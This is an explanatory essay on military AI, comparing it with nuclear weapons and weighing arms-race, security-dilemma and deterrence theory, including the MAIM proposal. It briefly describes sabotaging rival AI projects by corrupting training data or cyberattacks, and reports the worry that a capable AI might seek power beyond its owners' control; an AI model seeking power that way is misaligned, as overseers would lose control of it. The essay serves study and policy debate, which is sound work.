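# Military AI, the comparison with nuclear weapons, and the effect of arms races on safety and ethics

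## What military AI is and what an arms race means

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from scheduling cargo flights to selecting targets. Many states are adopting it while the companies that build the most capable AI models race one another. Researchers disagree about whether military AI is strategically comparable to nuclear weapons, and about whether competition leads states and companies to put less effort into safety and ethics.

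Autonomous weapons were already a subject of public debate when AI and robotics researchers released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) on 28 July 2015. The letter, hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It described the choice as whether to start "a global AI arms race" or prevent one, and noted that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no costly or scarce raw materials. An early count by the institute listed 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers. Diplomats also focused mostly on autonomous weapons at first. Since 2023 they have paid growing attention to military AI as a whole, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military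 Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the first United Nations meeting on this wider subject, held in Geneva in June 2026.

### What armed forces use AI for

The broad meaning of the term has some official support. In 2023 the United States drew up a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 47 states had endorsed by that November (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). Steene, who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks explain its wording in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They take AI to mean the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Under military AI they include its use in weapons, but also in payroll, promotions, merging intelligence data, and software that helps leaders make decisions.

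Logistics is among the least dramatic uses of military AI. US Transportation Command moves American troops and cargo around the world. During the 2026 war with Iran, its staff built a tool that summarizes a day's aircraft and cargo data for the commander, including late movements, in about 15 seconds. According to the command's chief data and AI officer, four or five people used to spend hours on the same job (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

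The tool runs on the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the company Palantir that is also used for intelligence analysis. Maven combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified reports on one screen, and its image-recognition models identify and track possible targets.

Decision-support systems go beyond describing a situation and propose what to do about it. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one such project, built on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision). Maven is also used for decision support. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people now use it, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer has said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That figure shows the pace of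 the strikes, but not how many targets the software proposed or how many of those proposals were sound.

Autonomous weapons, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The open letter's example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet pre-defined criteria. A remotely piloted drone does not count if a person makes all the targeting decisions. States still disagree about the definition. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore want it to require all three functions, because a looser one might include guided missiles, while most other states hold that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

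In cyber operations, AI can help protect power grids and other critical infrastructure by detecting intruders in a network, but it can also help attackers target that infrastructure. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a summary of governments' views, mentions both uses.

These systems are technically very different, and they fail in different ways. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) therefore discusses the difficulties of intelligence processing, target recommendation, logistics and administration separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, sorts military applications by whether they involve lethal force and how much of the decision the machine makes. This classification is a useful start, but non-lethal uses can still cause harm. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*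 (2026), the general in charge of Transportation Command warns that an enemy could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence".

### Three contests under one name

Politicians and journalists use "AI race" for at least three contests, which have different entrants and different prizes.

States compete to adopt AI for their armed forces. Success depends on how quickly a military can buy, test and learn to use the technology, and a country with excellent AI companies may still do this badly. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier and Pentagon analyst now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gave one reason in an interview with the Carnegie Council. In 1960 the US Defense Department accounted for 36 per cent of the world's spending on research and development. Its share has since fallen to 3 per cent, so it has to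 import AI from the commercial sector through a procurement system built for technology that moved from the military to the commercial sector.

States also compete for leadership in AI generally. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, like electricity or computing. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, expects the larger long-term advantages to come from civilian uses, because productivity gains compound and wealth eventually buys military power. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head while Russia's rose by 7 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. Governments pursue this kind of lead through industrial policy and export controls on advanced chips, and weapons orders are a small part of the effort.

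Finally, companies compete to build the most capable models. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes this as an ordinary business rivalry among dozens of private firms, best measured by revenue and market share, and concludes that "arms race" is the wrong phrase for it. His description fits the firms' motives better than the effects of their work, since a commercial product such as Maven can become central to a military campaign.

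These contests intensify one another, but evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of another. A company's new data centre is not a weapons purchase, and a ban on chip exports does not show that any army has deployed military AI. Scharre likewise argues that adding private investment to military spending makes the total much larger but weakens the case for calling the result an *arms* race.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

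An arms race, in the sense used by scholars of war, is an abnormally fast military build-up by two or more rivals, each driven by the other. The standard historical cases are the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a strict test in 1979. As Scharre sets it out, it has four conditions:

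- Military spending grows abnormally fast in two or more states at the same time.
- The military rivalry causes the growth, and domestic forces unrelated to it do not.
- The states' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on one another.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace took 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as the historical norm for growth in military spending. In arms races, the "abnormally fast" growth was above 10 per cent and sometimes as high as 20 to 25. A budget doubles in 14 to 18 years at the normal rate, in a little over seven years at 10 per cent, and in about three at 25 per cent. By this test, a state that modernises its forces with a rival in mind, but at the ordinary pace, is not in an arms race. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, though most look for rapid growth of some kind. In 2021, Scharre judged that military spending on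 AI fell far short of an arms race.

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) defines arms races in order to test whether they lead to war. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each major power's arms spending, took the rate of increase before a dispute, and multiplied the two rivals' rates together. Multiplying gives a higher score when both states increase spending quickly at the same time. Two states with growth of 12 per cent each score 144, whereas a pair with growth of 20 and 2 per cent scores only 40. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the 71 other disputes.

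The gap is enormous, and other researchers soon challenged it. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample, 1997) recounts the main complaints, that both the index and the sample of disputes were flawed. States that expect a war also tend to arm for it, so the build-up may be a sign of coming war rather than its cause. Wallace claimed only that arms races are at the least an early warning, and that they "may well" play a central part in escalation.

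The security dilemma is a broader idea and doesn't depend on a threshold of spending. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a situation in which many of the ways a state tries to increase its own security make other states less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours, but states rarely have that option. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy also threatened every country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British objected that it could only be meant for attack, since a German victory at sea would expose Britain to invasion, while a British one would not bring an army nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks they were half right, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the Royal Navy had always threatened Germany's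 colonies and trade.

Jervis analyses the problem with two simple games in which each side chooses to hold back or to arm. In both, each side ranks mutual arming third and holding back alone last. In the Stag Hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best and arms only out of fear that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to arm while the other holds back, so it is tempted to arm as well as afraid not to. Arming is the only rational choice in a single round, but if the game is repeated, holding back can be rational too, because it can lead the other side to hold back later. Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the Persian frontier before Russia did. Its author reasoned that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off.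 He therefore recommended building, but he did not list the case in which neither built.

A security dilemma can exist at low levels of spending, and an arms race can occur without one, for example between two states that both intend to attack. Scharre argues that "security dilemma" describes military AI much better than "arms race" does. In his main example, one state automates its forces to react faster. Its rivals may then feel obliged to automate too, and all of them could end up with less control over their own forces and no relative gain. He also cites a caution from the political scientist Charles Glaser that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself and may even deter aggression. The harm comes from how the rival responds, which for AI might include fielding systems before testing them properly.

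### Strategic stability and the second strike

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons use two more terms. Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed rival feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack.

If two rivals keep all their missiles in silos that the other side can locate and destroy, waiting in a crisis could mean losing the whole arsenal, so an ambiguous radar signal becomes a reason to fire. If each moves some missiles to submarines that the other cannot find, neither gains much by going first, and both can wait for better information. Jervis argues more generally that states "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace" if a surprise attack cannot destroy them. But if one state is safe because it is far stronger than the rest, its neighbours will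 feel threatened and arm. The situation is calmer when each side can survive an attack and retaliate, but neither can shield itself from the other's retaliation.

### Safety investment and ethics investment

Safety and ethics are different things, although people who worry that competition erodes standards often speak of them as one. Safety investment is the time, money or computing power spent, or the speed given up, to make a system reliable and controllable. Ethics investment is the effort a military makes, and the uses it gives up, to keep a system within legal and moral limits.

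Much safety investment pays for test and evaluation, the checks a military runs before and after fielding a system to find out whether it works safely and as intended. The V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, shows what can happen when testing is cut, though it is not an AI system. Its developers planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a descending rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. They ran 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 an Osprey crashed in that condition, killing 19 service members. Scharre, who describes the case, quotes the programme manager blaming a funding deadline, so a military can evidently cut testing even without a close rival.

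A Pentagon directive that Steene and Jenks described in 2023 is an example of ethics investment. It required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Such reviews take time and can end in a refusal, and a military that accepts them gives up some weapons it could have had. Ethics investment also includes legal reviews, training in the law of armed conflict and a requirement for human judgement over lethal force.

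A military AI system can be safe but unethical, or the reverse. A quadcopter that identifies and kills members of one ethnic group, a use the open letter's signatories feared, might pass every reliability test, but using it would still be a crime. A ship's automated missile defence may satisfy every lawyer and then fire on a friendly aircraft because of a software fault. The 2023 declaration treats legal review and technical testing as separate measures, and the United Nations summary lists malfunctions and poor testing separately from legal and ethical concerns.

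Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it for errors, falls under both headings. A military may insist, on ethical grounds, that an officer approve every strike. But an officer who has seen the software get it right two hundred times and has ten seconds to decide may approve by reflex. The declaration's remedy is to train the people who use or approve a system until they understand what it can and cannot do.

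## How military AI resembles and differs from nuclear weapons

Whether AI is comparable to nuclear weapons depends partly on the kind of AI. Today's military AI consists of tools such as Maven and the guidance software in drones. Many writers who make the comparison mean superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass people in every intellectual field, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would at least match people at most valuable tasks. The table below compares today's systems and a possible superintelligence with nuclear weapons.

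| Feature of nuclear weapons | Today's military AI | A possible superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One weapon can destroy a city | No | Perhaps, through other weapons |
| They arrived suddenly and visibly | No | Perhaps suddenly, but not visibly |
| Rivals can usually tell who has them | Only in part | Probably not at first |
| They are hard to copy | No, except for the most capable models | Depends on the computing power needed |
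| Their civilian uses are narrow | No | No |
| Governments own them | Mostly no | Not if companies build it first |
| Inspectors can count them | Drones yes, software no | No |
| They have no aims of their own | Mostly yes | Perhaps not |

### The case for the comparison

Nuclear weapons made strategists rethink what armed forces were for. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that a military's chief purpose had been to win wars, but from then on must be to avert them. Iskander Rehman, who quotes Brodie in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks superintelligence could force a similar change. He considers the nuclear analogy imperfect but useful, because no other field of strategy covers escalation and rivals who can destroy each other so thoroughly.

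Some of the people who lead or supply armed forces already compare AI with nuclear weapons. Vladimir Putin has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear programme, as McNamara reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google whose companies now make military drones, has compared AI's effect on war to that of nuclear weapons, according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). The Pentagon's AI strategy predicts that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", but the strategy's goal is a force that fights better. Brodie argued that a major war had become too dangerous to fight at all, and today's military AI has not led any government to a similar conclusion.

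Military AI also resembles nuclear weapons in that states fear coming second. Rehman describes a scenario in which the first state with superintelligence could get past any cyber defence and disable its enemies' command systems. He cites a report that likens that state's advantage to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers the prospect of one state's dominance so threatening that it calls for a new system of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

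The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any lead in AI would be decisive enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that to disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would need an extremely complex operation to work the first time without a realistic test, while the defender could use decoys and move its weapons at random. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade such a rival. If he is right, superintelligence could greatly change the balance of power, but nuclear weapons would still protect the states that have them. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a mistaken fear of a first-mover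 advantage could still lead to an attack.

Albert Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer warned of nuclear catastrophe after 1945, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have more recently warned of catastrophe from AI. A 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement is about how bad the outcome could be. It doesn't imply that AI works like a weapon, since it also lists pandemics, which don't. McNamara also describes experts who see little hard evidence of an existential risk and think the nuclear parallel distracts from more likely problems, such as faults in AI that runs national infrastructure.

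In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026), Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and film-maker, expects that being a superpower will require investment on the scale of the American and Soviet nuclear programmes. His main evidence is the drones already in use in Ukraine, which by his account made more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025. He predicts that enormous drone forces run by AI in large data centres will follow. He sees AI and nuclear weapons as similar mostly in cost and stakes. His list of what will determine military power begins by "leaving aside nuclear weapons", and he thinks AI weapons are much easier to spread and hide. He discloses holdings in Nvidia, several AI start-ups and six AI venture funds, which stand to gain from the spending he recommends.

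### Destructive power and the moment of arrival

A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city. AI software does its damage through other weapons, by making them more accurate or letting an army use more of them. One Ukrainian company provides AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. According to figures cited by Steckler, a former army aviation officer, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This roughly fivefold gain matters a great deal to an army, but each drone still carries the same small warhead. Steckler also finds that most drones in Ukraine are far from autonomous. All of them still need at least one human pilot. Ferguson's strike figures are therefore better evidence of the importance of drones than of the importance of AI.

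A superintelligence could be far more destructive, though through other means. Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about AGI that helps individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. This would disperse destructive power, whereas nuclear weapons concentrated it in a handful of states.

Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly. Japan surrendered within days of the explosions over Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and other governments could see why the bomb mattered. Military AI has arrived more gradually. Maven, for example, has been in development since 2017 and has grown incrementally. Superintelligence might emerge quickly if AI systems began to improve themselves, but Rehman expects people to recognise it slowly, especially if it does not look like human intelligence.

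### What rivals can see, copy and count

In August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters. Some senior American officials still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that their country had lost its monopoly until they saw further intelligence. Rehman contrasts this case with superintelligence, which may leave no such trace. If officials doubted physical samples, they would find it even harder to agree on what a rumour about a rival's AI model meant.

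The filters could detect a test but not the years of laboratory work before it, so Washington learned of the Soviet bomb only once it existed, though it could then be certain of it. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model inside a data centre with no outward sign. Outsiders may be able to estimate the size of the building and its power supply, but not what the model can do. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, warns that discoveries made in a small data centre might be almost impossible for an adversary to see.

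Today's military AI is also only partly visible to rivals. They can watch drones and count air strikes, but they cannot easily tell how much the software contributed. Even commercial AI has surprised governments, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek made capable models at a lower cost than American observers expected. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge one another's progress. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer, a minority view among people who worry about racing.

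AI is also much easier to copy. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas many AI methods can be copied from published text. A second article from the Modern War Institute argues that because developers release such detailed technical reports, the knowledge and the means to use it are more accessible than in any earlier rivalry over military technology. Ferguson notes that anyone can download thousands of models from the website Hugging Face.

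The most capable models are an exception, because they take so much computing power to train. The largest models of early 2026 had used more than ten billion times as much as the largest of 2010, according to Pruet and colleagues, and only a few countries produced models at the frontier. Nobody yet knows how much computing power superintelligence would need. If it needs far more than current models, perhaps only the United States and China could build it, and it would be scarce, as nuclear weapons were in 1950. If it needs little, small groups might have it soon after the first state does.

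AI systems are also harder to count than ships or ballistic missiles, as Scharre observes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. An inspector could count drones, but two identical drones may have very different abilities after one gets a software update. As rough substitutes, OpenAI's paper proposes measuring how fast a country can produce AI output of a given quality and how quickly it could turn its computing power to national use in an emergency. Both measure capacity, much as steel production once did, but neither shows what a country is doing with it.

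### Civilian uses, private owners and control

Nuclear technology's civilian uses, chiefly power stations, are narrow and need distinctive facilities. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. An army can use the same language model as a law firm. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, adds that foundation models, large models that underlie many applications, make it cheap to adapt a civilian product for military use. States may then mistake one another's commercial projects for military ones. They may make the same mistake about a superintelligence, which could presumably design a drug or a weapon equally well.

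Governments develop, maintain and guard nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. The US government isolated the Manhattan Project scientists who built the first atomic bombs, whereas AI companies keep valuable models on commercial networks that foreign spies can attack. A company might also refuse to share its technology with the government in a crisis. But Rehman also gives reasons to think private ownership may not last. Abraham Lincoln took over the telegraph network during the American Civil War, and the United States could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel AI companies to support a war effort. A government that believed superintelligence was close would have a strong motive to do so.

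A nuclear weapon can explode by accident, but it has no aims. Keeping it safe mainly means controlling people, through locks and chains of command. Advanced AI also raises the alignment problem, the difficulty of keeping a system's goals and actions compatible with what its owner wants. Rehman finds no nuclear equivalent. McNamara summarises Hinton's worry that a capable system might seek power as a step towards some other goal, because power helps with almost any task. The guidance module on a cheap drone poses no such danger, although it may guide the drone to the wrong vehicle. The general-purpose models now inside Maven are a less clear case, since their developers do not fully control how they behave. For superintelligence, alignment could be the most important difference from nuclear weapons, because whoever builds it first might not control it.

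### AI as a general-purpose technology

Many of these differences arise because AI, as Scharre argues, is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use the comparison with electricity to develop a theory of how such technologies change armed forces. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has a wide variety of uses across many industries, and depends on other inventions for most of its benefits. Screws don't qualify because, although every industry uses them, they do only one job. Nor does nuclear fission, because it has few military uses beyond nuclear weapons.

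The process is slow because it depends on other inventions. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories to give each machine its own motor. Industry had its first practical dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Armed forces were also slow, as when the US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

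Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, a narrower technology from the same period. The first modern submarine entered American service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Russia kept up fairly well in submarines, which needed a small group of specialists, but its electrical industry was weak and it fell far behind in military communications. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned its marching orders from poorly protected messages and captured 100,000 men.

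A state can acquire nuclear weapons through one concentrated programme, as North Korea did despite its very poor economy. To benefit fully from AI, a state would need engineers, data and suitable organisations throughout its armed forces. So although AI models can be easy to copy, an army can download one in an afternoon and still take years to use it well.

Based on the timetable for electricity, Ding and Dafoe estimate that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They concede that a single historical case provides limited support, and a footnote cites evidence that the delays have shortened with each new technology. They still expect AI to transform armed forces profoundly, but through thousands of improvements rather than one decisive weapon.

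### Whether recent progress weakens the argument

Ding has kept to his position even though AI models improved extremely fast in 2025 and 2026. He repeated it in December 2025 on Good Authority's podcast *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). In a later interview with the South China Morning Post, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he said that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would decide the contest between the United States and China. He and Dafoe warned specifically against confusing rapid technical progress with rapid military adoption, so testing his position requires evidence about military use, not just better models.

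Steckler reports that, according to an official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, image recognition raised the number of targets that staff could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. The whole increase took less than a decade. Software also spreads over networks that already exist, whereas electricity needed new wires and power stations.

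But faster targeting did not speed up everything else. The strikes on Iran averaged about 340 targets a day, far below the 5,000 that the software could supposedly help process. Aircraft, munitions or the people approving strikes may have been the limit, or commanders may not have wanted to hit more. Steckler adds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success. He lists eight barriers to wider adoption, including military culture, industrial capacity, testing and making systems work together. The US Army, for example, took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Drones face physical limits too, because the best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions.

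In Steckler's judgement, a major war would lower most of these barriers, but it could not create drone factories or retrain an army overnight. The Pentagon is trying to speed up adoption in peacetime. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes how the department now treats adoption as a race won by the side that learns and fields new systems fastest. Pentagon planners in effect agree with Ding about what matters, but not with his timetable.

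Progress since 2021 has made the 2050s look much too late for intelligence analysis and targeting, which AI has already changed. The argument for slow adoption still holds for robotic weapons and for the reorganisation of whole armed forces. It is weakest for superintelligence. New technologies have spread slowly because people had to invent complementary tools, write software and redesign organisations, and a superintelligence could do much of that work itself. It would still need factories, and generals would still have to accept its advice.

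### OpenAI's interviews with security experts

OpenAI published its paper on these questions in February 2026. Pruet and colleagues reviewed earlier research and conducted interviews, and they thank 18 people by name, including the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, the former navy secretary Richard Danzig and the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, Jack Shanahan. Several others were serving officials at nuclear weapons laboratories, and one was OpenAI's chief economist. The paper does not list the interview questions, explain how Pruet and colleagues chose the interviewees or report how many held each opinion. It is therefore better evidence of the range of views among senior people than of how common each view is.

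The paper covers general AI systems that plan and reason, not narrower uses such as image recognition and the final stages of targeting. According to the paper, the closest historical parallel may be the early Cold War, when governments had to rethink security around several powerful new technologies and survived partly by luck. The comparison is more with that period of adjustment than with nuclear weapons themselves. The paper predicts that AI's most important effects will be indirect, like those of the marine chronometer, a clock made for commercial navigation that also let European navies reach distant countries.

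AI could upset military plans without being a weapon. Suppose, for example, that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and navies might be able to find missile submarines designed to stay hidden for decades. This example is hypothetical, and how AI will actually affect the pace of such research is one of the main uncertainties.

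The comparison with nuclear weapons also depends on whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or in jumps. If they are gradual, as Ding expects, a state that is behind has time to adapt and little reason to attack. If a small lead suddenly becomes decisive, the comparison looks much stronger. The paper explains how this could happen in military planning. Some traps look harmless until several moves later, so a modest increase in computing power could make a large difference if it lets one side's AI plan just far enough ahead to set traps that its opponent cannot see.

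None of the interviewees felt able to predict which future would come about. Many considered adoption the decisive problem, and Danzig compared the armed forces to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Shanahan, however, thought AI could become a central driver of strategic stability. The authors conclude that this uncertainty may have produced a "false stability", in which governments put off costly changes because experts disagree about whether the changes are needed. They call for a large research effort, with AI companies supplying technical knowledge as nuclear scientists did in the Cold War.

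That recommendation suits their employer, OpenAI, which sells the models that governments would learn with. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* (Achiam), the company newsletter that presented the paper, OpenAI's head of national security policy warned that governments which wait for certainty may lose time to competitors who are "learning by doing". Pruet had reached a similar view before he joined the company. In November 2025 he was at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, where he co-wrote *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). It argued that existing US defence plans could not by themselves protect the country against new threats from AI. Three of the 18 people interviewed were leaders of Los Alamos.

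## Whether nuclear deterrence and arms control carry over to AI

Pruet and colleagues suggest that the early Cold War is the closest parallel to the present. That rivalry stopped short of nuclear war partly because of luck, and partly because of deterrence and arms control. Deterrence made a first strike irrational, because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Arms control limited some of the weapons that most threatened this balance.

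Nuclear deterrence and arms control took decades to develop, and AI rivals might not have as long to learn. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount how American policy first tried to lock in a numerical lead over the Soviet Union, then came to rely on secure retaliation as the lead shrank. The major treaties followed only after both sides had built larger warheads, missiles that carried several warheads, and missile defences.

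### How mutual sabotage would work

The most developed attempt to apply deterrence to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with colleagues including Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers and the Pentagon. The proposal concerns superintelligence, not the drones and targeting software that armies use now.

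In this argument, one state's rush to superintelligence could endanger the rest in two ways. The state might lose control of the system, or it might keep control and use the system to dominate everyone else. Its rivals lose in both cases, so they have a reason to stop the project without knowing which would happen. A bid for sole control of advanced AI therefore triggers sabotage, which has to come before the bid succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster.

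They describe a ladder of responses:

- Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
- Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or degrade the training process, so that the finished model disappoints.
- Open cyberattacks disable power plants or the cooling systems of data centres.
- Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres, a step the proposal calls probably unnecessary.
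- The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

On this account, the threat should remain credible because large AI projects are hard to protect. No one can reliably defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. It would still be exposed to hackers, disloyal staff, and sabotage by rivals during construction. A state that expects to lose its project has little reason to start.

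Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists but needs care to stay stable. They want governments to explain in advance how their responses would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They would put data centres far from cities and develop better cyberweapons to give leaders an option between firing missiles and doing nothing. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI, to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones.

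### MAIM against the conditions of nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an unmistakable act, whereas MAIM requires a state to act on a judgement about what a rival's project will become. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal suggests. Even a spy inside the data centre might not be able to tell whether a project had become dangerous, because AI already helps people do AI research and there is no agreed point at which helping becomes taking over the research. A government could easily attack a harmless project or act too late against a dangerous one.

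The historical record is also mixed on whether great powers attack a rival's decisive weapon before it is ready. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not bomb the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969 but held back. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the computer worm Stuxnet later damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons with which to reply. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent, and it is a good one for covert sabotage, though it only delayed Iran's programme. These cases make the lower rungs of the ladder between the United States and China quite believable, but they give much less reason to expect either country to fire missiles at the other's territory.

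Retaliation also has to be assured. A missile submarine at sea can retaliate whatever the enemy does to protect its own cities, whereas MAIM works only as long as the target stays vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which it considers dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* is partly inconsistent on this point, because it also recommends better security to keep terrorists and other thieves from stealing AI models, and that security would keep out many saboteurs too. The superpowers had a similar problem with missile defence and solved it for a time with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which both agreed to remain largely undefended. But it is hard to imagine a government or a company agreeing to leave its data centres open to foreign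 hackers.

The consequences are also much less certain. Everyone knew roughly what a nuclear war would do to Moscow or Washington. Sabotage of an AI project might delay it by a week, by several years, or by almost nothing if engineers had a copy of the model elsewhere. A leader who believes that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance might therefore risk being sabotaged. The saboteur cannot be sure what it would suffer in return either, since a missile strike on a data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power's homeland.

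MAIM could recreate the pressure to strike first that second-strike forces relieved. A state that fears a rival's superintelligence may think that every week of waiting brings it closer to being helpless. The strength of this pressure depends on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, a question from the previous section. If Fearon is right that it could not, the threatened state can rely on its own nuclear weapons and has less need to strike first. If it could, MAIM is more necessary but also more dangerous, because the state has more reason to strike early.

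In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if no one had proposed a theory of it, but governments can choose whether to add the stabilising measures that could turn these threats into deterrence. A defender of MAIM can also argue that deterrence does not require perfect observation, because a project large enough to seek such dominance would need thousands of people and enormous amounts of electricity, and its leaders would have to worry that a single leak could expose it.

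This argument supports the prediction that states will sabotage one another's AI projects better than it supports the claim that the result will be stable. States may well attempt sabotage, but it doesn't follow that the prospect of it will stop them from starting such projects, or that the sabotage will stay at the lower levels of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* is less hostile to MAIM than most critics are. It does not count MAIM as a form of racing, because deterrence that worked would slow both sides down.

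### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Arms control agreements need some way to catch cheating. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but permitted another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. As Fujimoto and Benz explain, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads, without having to open the missile or learn how the warheads worked. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic warheads, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. It expired in February 2026.

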